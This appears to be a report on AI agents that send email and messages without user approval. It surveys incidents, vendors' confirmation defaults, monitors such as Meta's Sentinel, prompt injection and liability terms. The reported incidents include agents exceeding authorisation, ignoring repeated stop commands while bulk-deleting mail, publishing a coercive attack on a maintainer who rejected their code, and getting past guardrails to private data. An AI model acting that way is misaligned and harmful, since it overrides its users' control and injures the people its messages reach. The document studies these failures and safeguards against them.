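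At the end of January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5.30 each morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. By his account in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. Boyd called it a "half-baked rudimentary piece of software".

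Boyd had let the agent send messages, but he had not asked it to write to everyone he knew. Simple software limits would have contained the damage even without a confirmation box. The cap in Nylas' recipe would have stopped the agent at 200 messages that day, and a list of permitted recipients would have kept it from messaging random contacts.

This kind of mistake is more awkward in a chat app than in a work mailbox, because the contacts include family, friends and people the user hasn't written to in years. Another OpenClaw agent messaged its owner's girlfriend on WhatsApp. A partner can quickly get an explanation, but an old acquaintance who receives a strange message may stop replying.

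### A forum post that a colleague acted on

The case with the most serious consequences happened inside Meta in March 2026. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and the employee who had asked followed it. For about two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The Information first reported the incident, and Meta confirmed it and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

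The engineer had authorised an analysis for private use. If the agent had shown the answer first, the engineer could have withheld it only by noticing the error or deciding that an AI's advice didn't belong on the forum. Someone who asks an agent about a technical problem may not know the answer, so q, the share of bad messages that review catches, could be low here even for an attentive reader.

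The message caused damage because a person acted on it, as can happen with a wrong appointment or a wrong price. Stanton's email, by contrast, mattered only because nobody had approved it. The case also shows that internal messages can be dangerous. Checking only what leaves the company, as some of Sacra's interviewees do, would have missed both the Meta post and Mac's bank balances.

### Mail and posts to strangers

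The agents described so far had users with accounts and reputations to protect. Other agents have written to people who had no connection with whoever was running them.

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, received an effusive email thanking him for his contributions to computing. It came from a Claude model in AI Village, a public experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives AI models their own computers and email accounts and sets them goals. That day's goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Pike responded with a furious public post about the AI industry and the resources it consumes.

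Willison traced the email through the project's public logs, which makes this one of the better-documented cases. The agent had worked out Pike's address from the record of a code change. Nobody had to approve the email, because the experiment was meant to test what the models would do without much direction. The project responded by telling its agents not to send unsolicited email.

A confirmation step might not have stopped the email to Pike, because the text was polite and the staff who set the goal might well have approved it. Pike objected to receiving it at all, since unprompted thanks from a machine are worth very little. The experiments on AI-written congratulations are consistent with this objection.

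A far more hostile case involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code, and Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires any new code to involve a human who can show that they understand the change. The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh's character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

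At first nobody knew whose agent it was. The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, according to his follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software and denied having told it to write the attack, but the agent's instructions had encouraged strong opinions and told it not to back down. The operator has an obvious reason to play down their part, so it remains uncertain how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. Many other people saw the article and the rejected code change, which were both public.

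Send confirmation protects a recipient only if the person who approves messages has a reason to care about the recipient. An anonymous operator has little reputation at stake and might have approved the article or enjoyed it. Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop policy kept the code out, as intended, but a project cannot control what an agent publishes elsewhere after being turned away.

### Summer Yue's lost instruction

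The best-known case of an agent losing its instruction to wait for approval is Summer Yue's, although her agent deleted messages and sent none. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, she had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and had tried it on a dummy inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her real one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the volume of mail triggered compaction, the resulting summary of earlier context left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

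Yue typed "Stop don't do anything" and then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was using, as she recounts in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She later called the incident a "rookie mistake".

Her test was a sensible precaution, but it missed the problem because the small inbox fitted into the context window. The agent still had the instruction there, so it waited. In the larger inbox it lost the instruction and didn't wait. A trial on 20 emails therefore doesn't show how an agent will behave with 20,000, and the same would be true of a trial run for an agent that sends mail.

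After the deletions, the agent acknowledged that it had violated her instructions and saved a rule in its memory against bulk email operations without explicit approval. The rule may help if the software loads it into every session, but it is still an instruction, and the agent could violate it as it did the earlier ones.

An agent that answers mail could fail in the same way with worse results. If it had sent 200 replies before Yue reached her computer, the recipients would already have received them.

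### The cases compared

| Case | Who received it | Why no confirmation stopped it | Documented harm | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton, Instinct | Not named | No gate, or one already open | Lost trust in the product | Stanton; the company acknowledged users' concerns |
| ChatGPT and the FBI | The FBI, allegedly | Unknown | None confirmed | An unnamed user |
| Mac, Grok Bot | Colleagues on Slack | Agents shared access; nothing held the post | Loss of financial privacy | Press report; manuals confirm the shared access |
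| Boyd, OpenClaw | Boyd, his wife, random contacts | Full access to the chat app | Nuisance; lost trust in the product | Boyd |
| Meta's internal agent | Employees on a forum | The agent posted a private analysis | Two-hour data exposure | Meta |
| Pike, AI Village | A stranger | No reviewer, by design | Anger and wasted time | Pike; public logs |
| Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun | The public | No reviewer, apparently by design | A public attack on his character | Shambaugh; public posts; the operator in part |
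| Yue, OpenClaw (deletion) | Nobody | Compaction dropped the instruction | Lost emails | Yue; her screenshots |

These cases show four different faults. Stanton's agent acted before she could approve the message, and the FBI allegation, if true, describes the same fault. Mac and Boyd had given more access than they realised or needed. Yue's only safeguard was an instruction to ask for confirmation. The agents that wrote to Pike and Shambaugh had no human reviewer. Meta's case doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, since the engineer was available to approve the post but had asked only for an analysis.

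An enforced approval step before each message would clearly have helped Stanton, Mac and Boyd. The agent would have had to ask Boyd to approve hundreds of messages, and Boyd would presumably have shut it down after the first few. Approval would have been less likely to prevent the Meta post and the email to Pike, because the reviewer might have seen nothing wrong with them, and it would not stop an attack that the operator approves of.

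An approval gate would have stopped the first deletion in Yue's case. But a person with a huge inbox to clear doesn't want to approve 200 deletions one by one, and she might soon have clicked "always allow". A list of proposed deletions that she could approve as a batch would have suited the job better, though the software would still have to block any deletion she hadn't approved.

None of these people describe approving a bad message without reading it, which is odd given how many testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command. People probably don't tell such stories. Admitting that they clicked yes would mainly embarrass them, whereas a complaint that an agent emailed a client without asking makes a good post. The log would also record the user's approval, so the vendor could reasonably say that the product had worked.

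Public cases are therefore an incomplete guide to what needs fixing. A vendor that responds only to them would add approval steps where there are none, but might do nothing about approval boxes that nobody reads. It might even add more boxes, which would make people read them less.

Most of the repairs were also of the weaker kind, new instructions to the agent. AI Village changed its agents' instructions, Yue's agent saved a rule in memory, and Bhatia told Instinct to ask next time. Spear Street's unspecified changes may have included a real gate. Instructions are quick to add and don't inconvenience the user, so they are a tempting response to an incident, but they don't fix the fault that Yue's case exposed.

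### What people lost

Lost trust in the product is the best-documented harm, because people acted on it or said so. Stanton disconnected her mailbox, and Boyd publicly dismissed OpenClaw. But people don't always lose trust after such an incident. Yue partly blamed herself, and Bhatia kept his agent.

The obvious harms in Mac's case are embarrassment and loss of privacy. His colleagues learned something he hadn't chosen to tell them, which a vendor's apology can't undo. The embarrassment is easy to infer but harder to measure.

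None of these cases documents a loss of trust between people who already knew each other, although damage to relationships is the reason most people would give for checking messages before they are sent. Pike and Shambaugh were strangers to the people behind the agents. Boyd's wife and the girlfriend on WhatsApp had good reason to be annoyed, but a few strange messages from a partner's new agent seem unlikely to do lasting damage. A user's standing with an employer, a client or a distant friend is more fragile, but none of the cases shows such a recipient losing trust in the user.

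The accounts also describe almost no material loss. The exposure at Meta was a security failure, though Meta denied that anyone had misused the data. Yue lost emails and Shambaugh lost time to a dispute he hadn't sought. None of the accounts documents a cancelled contract, a dismissal or a financial loss caused by an unreviewed message.

In the earlier calculation, a rare $100,000 mistake justified checking every draft. None of the cases here involved a loss on that scale. Such losses may happen without being reported, since a company that sent a confidential bid to a competitor would have strong reasons to keep quiet about it. But for now, the argument that the risk of disastrous emails justifies confirming every message is based on plausible reasoning rather than documented cases.

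### Why the cases give no rate

These case reports are not enough to estimate how risky auto-send is, because they don't include the total number of messages sent. They also cover only a handful of the bad messages, since most people who have a bad experience never publish it.

Public complaints give only a very rough idea of how often agents send bad messages, because the share of affected people who complain is unknown. Suppose agents sent 10 million unreviewed messages in a month and ten people each publicly complained about a bad one. If one in ten of those affected complained, there were 100 bad messages, or one in 100,000. If only one in 10,000 complained, there were 100,000 bad messages, or one in 100. A user should probably accept auto-send for ordinary mail at the first rate and refuse it at the second.

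The people in these cases are also unusually likely to be heard. Stanton is an investor, Mac runs a company, and Pike is famous among programmers. Yue's story had the added appeal of an alignment researcher at Meta losing control of an AI agent. An office manager whose agent did the same thing would have had more trouble getting attention.

Some weeks before the email to Pike, AI Village reported that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of them contained errors or fabrications. Those emails were worse in practical terms than the polite thank-you note to Pike, but they attracted far less attention.

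Registers of incidents have the same bias. The AI Incident Database lists one press report for the email from Stanton's account and 22 for a 2015 entry about inappropriate suggestions in Gmail's Smart Reply, a feature that sent nothing unless the user picked a suggestion. The number of reports reflects how amusing or alarming journalists found a story. The number of entries can also understate the number of events, because the database groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported. A hundred more early sends by Instinct could all be filed under Stanton's entry.

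Details also tend to grow as other writers retell a story. Stanton described one email, but the OECD's AI-generated summary states that Instinct "sent emails without user consent". The plural is accurate if Bhatia's case is included, but it suggests that this happened more often than Stanton reported. TechBriefly puts Yue's losses at more than 200 emails, while IBTimes UK writes of "thousands". Accounts of the cause also differ. IBTimes UK reports that the software allegedly misinterpreted Yue's instructions, which would require a different fix than if the software had lost them.

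Vivid failures get too much attention and quiet ones probably get too little. Suppose a user's old friend writes with news of a divorce, and the agent replies with two brisk, grammatical sentences. The friend is hurt and writes less often, but never mentions it. The user may notice months later that the friendship has cooled, but has no reason to connect this with a reply they never saw. Neither of them has an incident to post about. There would also be no report if a client was mildly put off by a reply and chose another supplier.

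These two biases don't cancel out, because over-reporting of vivid cases, such as rogue bots and public attacks, makes agents look more dramatic than they are, while under-reporting of dull cases makes ordinary mistakes look rarer than they are. A user could end up watching for an email to the FBI and miss a curt reply to a friend.

A single sound case is enough to support some conclusions. Yue's case shows that testing an agent on a small inbox doesn't make it safe on a large one, and Meta's shows that an unapproved internal post can cause a security incident. But the decision to use auto-send depends on how often such failures happen.

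A modest study could produce the missing rate. Researchers could ask 1,000 people who use auto-send to each read 50 randomly chosen messages their agent sent in the past month and mark any they would have stopped. If one message in 2,000 was bad, the 50,000 messages would contain about 25 bad ones, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40% either way. Users would miss some mistakes, so the result would be a minimum. Asking a sample of recipients too would be more awkward, but only they could identify the messages that looked fine to the sender and hurt the person who got them.

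## What products ask before sending, and how their defaults have moved

How much email agents send without the user reading it first depends primarily on each product's default settings. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft have each released an agent that asks before it sends email, at least by default, contrary to what one would expect from the two-vendor model. Their products differ more in what makes the agent ask and in how easily a user can turn that off.

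### OpenAI, from Operator to Dots

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which carried out tasks on websites through a browser. OpenAI wrote at launch that it "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as sending an email. OpenAI had trained the model to ask, so asking was not guaranteed. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, in May 2025, it still described confirmation as an aim.

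OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, to ask in the same way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator. OpenAI says the true rate is higher because the test counted many correct runs as failures. The agent asked before sending 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

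Taken at face value, 91% means an agent that sends 40 messages a day would send three or four of them without asking. At 99.9%, it would send one every 25 days without asking, and with an enforced gate it would send none. The three models scored within 1.3 points of each other, so changing the model made little difference at the time. They are old now, and their successors may well do better.

OpenAI built a second safeguard into the software. On sensitive sites such as webmail, ChatGPT agent's browser switched to Watch Mode, which paused the work if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The user therefore had to be present while the agent handled email, even if it failed to ask before sending. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit Watch Mode as its other safeguards improved and as it learned from real use.

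An always-on agent is meant to work while its user does something else. OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). While the user is away, a dot looks for ways to help by reading the connected apps with tools that can't change anything. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it.

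So the dot did most of the work unasked and stopped at the last step, as a product with send confirmation should. But each user can decide how much the dot may do without asking first, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users set these limits through a feature called Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before the dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). This is better than relying on an instruction typed in a chat, provided the check applies the rules outside the model's own context.

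Two later additions were cautious. Since 28 October, some users can text their dot, but through this feature the dot can text only its own user. It therefore can't repeat what OpenClaw did with Boyd's contacts, but it also can't text a plumber on the user's behalf. In November, OpenAI added a wallet. OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), a page of release notes, explains that before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with Face ID, Touch ID or similar.

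Nothing comparable seems to exist for email. A dot needs a fingerprint to buy a sweater, but a message offering a client a discount may need only a click, or no click if the user's rules allow it. The risk of a purchase is easy to see because it has a price, and there is an established system for disputing it. A careless promise to a client can cost far more than a sweater, but the user can't see the amount on the screen.

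### ChatGPT's permission levels

OpenAI's models can reach a mailbox through ChatGPT's connected apps as well as through Dots. By late August 2026, ChatGPT had up to four permission levels for these apps, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Under "Always ask", it requests approval even to read. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but requires it to ask before making changes. "Allow low-risk actions" lets it approve low-risk actions itself, while riskier ones may need confirmation or may fail. "Allow all actions" removes the prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer that last level as an account-wide setting, but it may be available for a single app or connected account.

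ChatGPT's approval card for an action sometimes includes an "Always allow" button. OpenAI withholds the button from actions that need additional safety review. It lists sending an email among the actions that may need such a review, so users may be able to let ChatGPT send some emails without asking, but not others. Members of employer-managed workspaces don't get the button.

That difference between personal and managed accounts fits the theory that products sold to companies keep confirmation longer. Someone with a personal account has no employer to require stricter settings and can turn off confirmation in one click.

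### Muse and the Sentinel

Meta (2026) launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. The agent keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when it needs approval, "like before it sends an email or makes a purchase". Users also choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it.

Muse differs from the other products in that the check happens outside the agent. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Suppose Muse has written the customer a reply offering Tuesday. The Sentinel looks for an existing policy that permits sending it. If it finds one, the reply goes out. Otherwise, the Sentinel notifies the user, who approves or refuses, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure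 by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains.

These requests go straight to the user without passing through the model, according to David Singleton, a Meta vice president. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to trick the agent that reads it. An agent tricked this way could describe a leak of the user's bank details as a routine reply. If the Sentinel writes the request itself, the user has a better chance of seeing what will actually be sent.

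Muse therefore has an enforced gate that explicitly covers email. Tarek Sheasha, another Meta vice president, says that the agent "can't override" the Sentinel. Losing an instruction in compaction, as in Summer Yue's case, would make no difference here, because the gate doesn't depend on the instructions in Muse's memory.

It is less clear whether a user can set email to "always allow". The Sentinel lets an action through when it finds a suitable policy, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, reports that it handles reading and writing separately and uses time-limited permissions. The system can evidently support a standing permission to send. In its launch announcement, Meta doesn't say whether users can apply such a permission to email, and it promises without exception that Muse checks first. If Meta does allow it, an expiry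 date would improve on most "always allow" buttons, since the permission would lapse unless the user renewed it.

Requiring approval for outgoing actions also doesn't protect users who approve messages without reading them, and it doesn't stop an agent from accessing private data. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that in tests before the launch, agents sometimes got past their guardrails and accessed private photos and records while processing untrusted material. An approval box would appear only if the agent then tried to send that data.

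Meta has so far kept its default of asking first. Muse still asked for approval of emails and purchases when it reached the European Union on 7 December, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). Bell's *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (2026), published a week earlier, described a way to share particular messages with the agent without giving it access to the whole inbox. This reduces how much private information a bad reply could contain, which no approval setting does.

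### The less restrictive agents

Testers were already using Instinct in August, a few weeks before Muse came out. The two are comparable because both are always-on personal agents that manage a person's email. Instinct sent messages for Stanton and Bhatia before they had approved them. In Bhatia's case, it seems to have been working towards an approved text, so it may well have been designed to ask before sending. But whatever mechanism it used to ask didn't block the message. Muse's Sentinel would have needed to find a permission for the same email before letting it be sent.

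OpenClaw, like Instinct, does not reliably ask before sending. It sent the students' email to a professor without showing a preview, and Yue had typed the instruction "confirm before acting" herself. OpenClaw users who want a dependable confirmation step may have to set one up, which suits programmers better than the people who now install agents from an app store.

### Claude and Copilot

Anthropic added sending to Claude's Gmail connector in 2026, with approval on by default. This is a modest step towards unreviewed sending. Users previously had to open Gmail and press Send, but now they only have to click "approve" in the chat window, which is easier to do without checking the message.

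Claude can also reach a mailbox through Claude for Chrome, an extension that operates websites in the user's browser. Users can allow a single action or always allow actions on a site. On a webmail site, the second choice would cover sending messages as well as archiving them, unless Anthropic requires approval for every action on that site. This permission is broader than Mistral's, which covers a single function, and users are unlikely to think of it as permission to send messages.

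Microsoft's Copilot Cowork has the most confusing label, Allow, which an administrator could easily assume means auto-send. It belongs to a setting, announced on 7 December, that lets administrators decide whether the agent may email people outside the organisation. The options are Allow, Require approval and Restrict, and under Allow, the default, each user still has to confirm an external email, according to KBY Technologies' *MC1583195*. Microsoft has not changed the default, but the new options let a company be stricter.

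The table compares the products. Its entries for Instinct and OpenClaw describe what users experienced, which may not match what the makers intended.

| Product and date | Default for sending | Can the user switch confirmation off? | Is the gate enforced? | Change since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Should ask | Unclear | No, the model learned to ask | Same aim in May 2025 |
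| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Asks | Unclear | No, but Watch Mode pauses work on email sites | Same default as Operator |
| Dots, September 2026 | Asks before sensitive actions | Partly, through Custom Rules | A separate check runs before actions | Stricter approval for purchases in November |
| Claude's Gmail connector, 2026 | Asks | Probably, since approval is described as a default | Unclear | Earlier version couldn't send |
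| Muse, September 2026 | Asks | Unclear for email | Yes, by the Sentinel | Same default at the EU launch |
| Copilot Cowork, December 2026 | Asks before external email | Unclear; administrators can tighten it | Unclear | Default kept, stricter options added |
| Instinct, August 2026 | Sent some mail before approval | Unclear | Not dependably | Maker blocked certain actions after complaints |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Sent an email without a preview | Users can tell it to ask | Not in Yue's case | Unclear |

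The table omits Google's Gemini agent, Claude Duet and email assistants such as Superhuman and Fyxer. It is therefore a better guide to general-purpose agents than to products built only to clear an inbox, where the pressure to stop asking before sending is probably strongest.

### How confirmation goes away while the default stays

A vendor can truthfully advertise that its agent asks before sending, even while a growing share of its users' mail goes out without the user reading it first. The simplest way this happens is through an "always allow" button, which lets a user's answer about one message change the rule for many others. ChatGPT has a similar button for low-risk actions, which approves the action on the screen and allows future low-risk actions on the same account.

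Mistral also lets users decide in advance. The settings page for each connected app lists its functions, including those that send, each with its own "Always allow" toggle. Setting permissions there is probably safer than doing so halfway through a task, because the user isn't in a hurry and can see that "send" is separate from "search". ChatGPT's settings have a similar advantage because users can choose a permission level for each connected account. Someone could let the agent reply freely from a shopping address and still confirm everything from their work account.

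A "low-risk" setting has a drawback that a plain list of functions doesn't, because the vendor decides what counts as low-risk and can change its mind. If OpenAI came to regard meeting confirmations as low-risk, users who had chosen that level would see fewer prompts without changing their settings. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this for email, but it would be a sensible product decision, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

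Products could also ask less often by treating approval of a plan as approval of its messages, which would mean asking once instead of 20 times. Muse develops a plan for a goal the user shares and then works on it by itself, but it still stops before each email. For someone selling a car, approving "negotiate with these five dealers and don't go below $9,000" may be enough supervision, but approving only a plan would be a poor way to handle letters to five family members.

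Custom Rules in Dots come close to this, because they let users authorise kinds of action ahead of time. How well they work will depend on how people write them. Even a narrow-sounding rule such as "Send invoices to existing clients" would allow an invoice for the wrong amount.

### Trial periods

Some vendors treat human review as something customers will eventually stop doing. Customer.io, which makes software for marketing messages, calls its draft queue temporary. The Nylas recipe for auto-send starts with at least 14 days in draft-only mode.

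A 14-day trial is a much better basis for auto-send than boredom, but it can be too short. At 40 drafts a day, the user sees 560 drafts. An agent that gets one draft in 200 wrong has about a 6% chance of producing no bad drafts in that time. If the user notices only 70% of bad drafts, the agent has about a 14% chance of appearing perfect, so the trial still exposes most agents with that error rate.

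A user with ten drafts a day sees only 140 in a two-week trial. The same agent has a 50% chance of making no mistakes in those drafts. If the user catches 70% of mistakes, the chance of catching none rises to 61%, so the trial is more likely than not to make the agent look flawless. Measuring the trial in messages instead of days would work better, because this user needs eight weeks to see as many drafts as the busier user sees in two.

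A trial can show that an agent handles routine mail well, but even a long one won't reveal a rare, costly mistake. In the earlier example, a $100,000 mistake came up once in 200,000 drafts, which is more than any user will check before switching on auto-send. Users need some other protection against these mistakes, such as holding all mail to certain clients, or all mail with attachments, for approval.

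### Software in place of a reviewer

Vendors can also let software decide whether a message is sent. The simplest kind follows fixed rules. In April 2026, Nylas (2026) extended its mail rules from incoming messages to those that agents send. A developer can block a competitor's domain or restrict an agent to an approved list of recipients. If the agent tries to write to anyone else, Nylas rejects the message before it reaches the mail provider and stores no sent copy.

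A rule that allows messages only to approved addresses applies the same way every time, and the model can't get around it by arguing. But the rule checks only the address, so it would let through an insulting letter to an approved client and block a polite reply to a new one.

The more ambitious safeguards use a model to judge each action. Anthropic reported that its automated reviewer for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user had authorised. Dots have a separate check, and Muse uses Sentinel to select which actions need the user's attention.

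An automated reviewer of this kind mostly checks whether the user has authorised the action. A good human reader would also check whether the email's content is right. For example, an authorised reply might offer a customer a meeting on Tuesday, when the user will be in Lisbon. A reviewer with access to the calendar could catch that mistake too, and might do so more reliably than a person who has already read dozens of drafts that day. Vendors would then have a good case for dropping confirmation on scheduling emails. Their case would be weaker for condolences, where the user may be the only one who knows what the recipient needs to hear.

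In ChatGPT, a sensitive action sometimes fails instead of producing an approval prompt. This is a safer way to skip confirmation because nothing is sent, but a user who finds that an important email never went out may look for a product that blocks fewer actions.

### Vendors that sell the approval step

Some vendors, including Protocol, Han AI, Ongage and AgentFM, advertise that their products ask for confirmation. Protocol, an app for coaches, has an assistant that holds each message to a client until the coach presses Send, edits it or discards it. According to Protocol's *Approvals & safety*, the app leaves out an "approve everything" switch "on purpose". Han AI's *Approvals* says that the assistant, which people use through Telegram, pauses by default before it sends email, spends money or contacts anyone outside the user's workspace.

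This is evidence of how these companies want customers to see them, but it doesn't show that customers choose them for it or that anyone reads the messages before pressing Send. Keeping the approval step still makes commercial sense in some markets. A coach has a few dozen clients who pay for personal attention, and could lose a noticeable part of the business by sending one of them a strange message about a bad knee. Protocol's customers are probably more careful than the average person with a full inbox, and in the two-vendor model, a vendor keeps the approval step if most of its buyers are careful.

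### Has competition worn the step away?

Five of the products can be compared over time. OpenAI's agents, Muse and Copilot Cowork still ask by default. Claude's Gmail connector went from not sending email to sending it with approval. Instinct became stricter, although Spear Street hasn't made clear whether every email now needs approval. None of the five has moved from asking before each message to sending without asking.

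That counts against the bleak version of the two-vendor model, in which rivals drop confirmation to win over buyers who dislike prompts. Muse fits that version least well. Meta entered a crowded market with an agent that interrupts its users, promoted the interruptions as a reason to trust it, and reached the top of the American iPhone chart. Three weeks later OpenAI released Dots, which also ask. Evidently an agent could ask for confirmation and still make a good first impression.

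This is limited evidence. Muse is free for most uses and comes from a company with billions of users, so it might have topped the chart with almost any settings. It has also been out for only three months, and Copilot Cowork's new options are even more recent. Competition over prompts may take longer to have an effect, since users' irritation builds up over hundreds of approvals.

Large vendors also have more to lose than the model's two identical firms. SiliconANGLE suggests that privacy could be "a tough sell" for Meta given its reputation, and one unauthorized email to a journalist would confirm many people's suspicions. In the model, k is the profit a vendor expects to lose to bad sends. Meta's k is high, and may be so high that dropping confirmation would never be profitable, however few buyers are careful.

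Vendors still face pressure to ask less often. Mathrubhumi complains that an agent which needs approval for every outgoing message can work only as fast as its user answers notifications. Vendors have responded mostly by adding exceptions. Operator's user had to be present while it handled email, whereas a ChatGPT user in 2026 can choose from up to four permission levels and leave a dot running overnight. The default has barely changed in 20 months, but it now applies to less of what the agent does. If competition is reducing confirmation, it is doing so through these exceptions, which a comparison of defaults will miss.

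Better models explain some of the change. OpenAI tied the future of Watch Mode to progress on its other safeguards, and few people would leave an agent running all night if it couldn't stay on task for more than ten minutes. In Claude Code, an automated reviewer has replaced most prompts by default. Anthropic argued that people weren't reading the prompts anyway and that software caught more problems. That argument rests on evidence about users and is fairly good, but it would also be convenient for a company under competitive pressure, so it doesn't rule out competition as a reason.

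### New entrants and incidents

The prediction that newcomers' agents ask less often fits these eight products reasonably well. The agents from the four large companies, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, all ask by default. Among four smaller projects, Protocol and Han AI ask, while Instinct and OpenClaw have sent mail without reliably getting approval. If size made no difference, both of the agents that don't reliably ask would come from smaller projects about 21% of the time. The pattern is therefore suggestive at best, and the eight products are not a random sample.

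Muse and Instinct are the closest match because they are the same kind of product at nearly the same date, and they differ in the predicted direction. Protocol's customers have clients to protect, so it is the kind of exception the theory allows for. Han AI is harder to reconcile with the theory. Asking by default has little downside for a small vendor if its users are happy to answer in a chat they already have open.

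The evidence on incidents is thinner. Instinct's maker tightened the product after testers complained, as predicted for the vendor involved, but it is less clear that its rivals followed. Muse launched 15 days after the first press report about Instinct, but Meta had been testing the agent internally for some time under the name Hatch, and two weeks is too short to design a separate security system. OpenAI had its own bad publicity in September, when the claim about the FBI email spread, but that was also too late to have shaped Dots much.

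Meta's agent can't send anything without passing a separate check, which may be a response to two earlier incidents. Yue lost control of her inbox in February, and in March an agent's unapproved post exposed company data for two hours. Meta's launch announcement mentions neither incident, so the connection is a guess.

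## Who answers for an unreviewed message: contracts, law and mail-provider rules

Little besides market pressure requires Meta, OpenAI or other vendors to keep asking users before an agent sends a message. When a message goes wrong, the user is usually responsible under the vendor's terms, and often under general law too. Legal risk therefore gives users more reason to leave confirmation on than it gives vendors to require it.

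### What users agree to

In August 2026, testers circulated screenshots of the terms of service for Instinct, the agent that sent Stanton's email without asking. According to *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*, a post by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software, the terms let the agent enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user, which covers far more than shopping. If Instinct told a caterer that its user would take the menu for 80 guests, the user would find it hard to argue that the agent lacked the authority to agree.

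Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes Instinct's terms as of 2 September. Under those terms, any purchase Instinct made counted as the user's own, and any dispute over it was between the user and the service that took the order, "not us". Norton sells a competing assistant, so it had a reason to pick out unflattering clauses. That version of the terms came after the testers' complaints, which suggests that Instinct's maker changed the product without taking on the risk of its purchases. Nobody appears to have reported a later change to those clauses.

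Jason Yeh, an investor and early user of Instinct, asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel (2026) recounts the incident from press reports in *EqualAI CEO*. Under the September terms, Yeh would have to raise the fee with the restaurant.

The larger vendors' terms are less blunt but have a similar effect. The Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms of four AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude. It found that all four implicitly left the risk with the user, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. ChatGPT's terms of January 2026 put the risk of using its output on the user. OpenAI has also long told users to check output before sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Someone who has switched on auto-send skips that check, which is unlikely to help them in a dispute with OpenAI.

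Meta revised Muse's terms, at least in Britain, before the UK launch on 24 November, after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer regulator. The CMA called the new terms fairer but didn't disclose which clauses had changed, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought, users have been solely responsible for their agents' "actions and omissions" since March. Muse's terms may well be gentler on users, because it is a mass-market product under regulatory scrutiny.

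Consumer law can also hold a vendor to its advertising. The CMA (2026) says that what a business tells people about an agent must be clear and not misleading. Meta promises that Muse needs authorisation before it sends an email. If Meta dropped that step but kept making the promise, it would risk enforcement in Britain, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims in the United States. The risk would be lower for a vendor that never promised to ask.

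Even with lawyers, business customers don't necessarily get much better terms. The trade publication Reworked found that every major enterprise AI provider excludes consequential losses and typically caps damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Suppose a firm pays $6,000 a year for an agent, and the agent emails a confidential bid to a competitor, which costs the firm $100,000 in profit. The firm could recover at most $6,000, and perhaps nothing, since courts often treat lost profit as a consequential loss. Under such terms, the vendor has little to lose from a harmful message beyond refunds and bad publicity.

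Individuals with small losses face another obstacle. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), people who use Grok agree, as far as the law allows, to give up class actions and to take disputes to a court in one of two Texas counties, and few would sue there over a $200 fee.

Companies that deal with other people's agents protect themselves too. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* reports that JPMorgan holds users responsible even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that Target treats any order from its own AI shopping assistant as authorised by the customer, but does not guarantee that the assistant will act as the customer intends. A user can therefore be liable to the other party for what an agent does and have no claim against the agent's vendor.

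### Deals that nobody read

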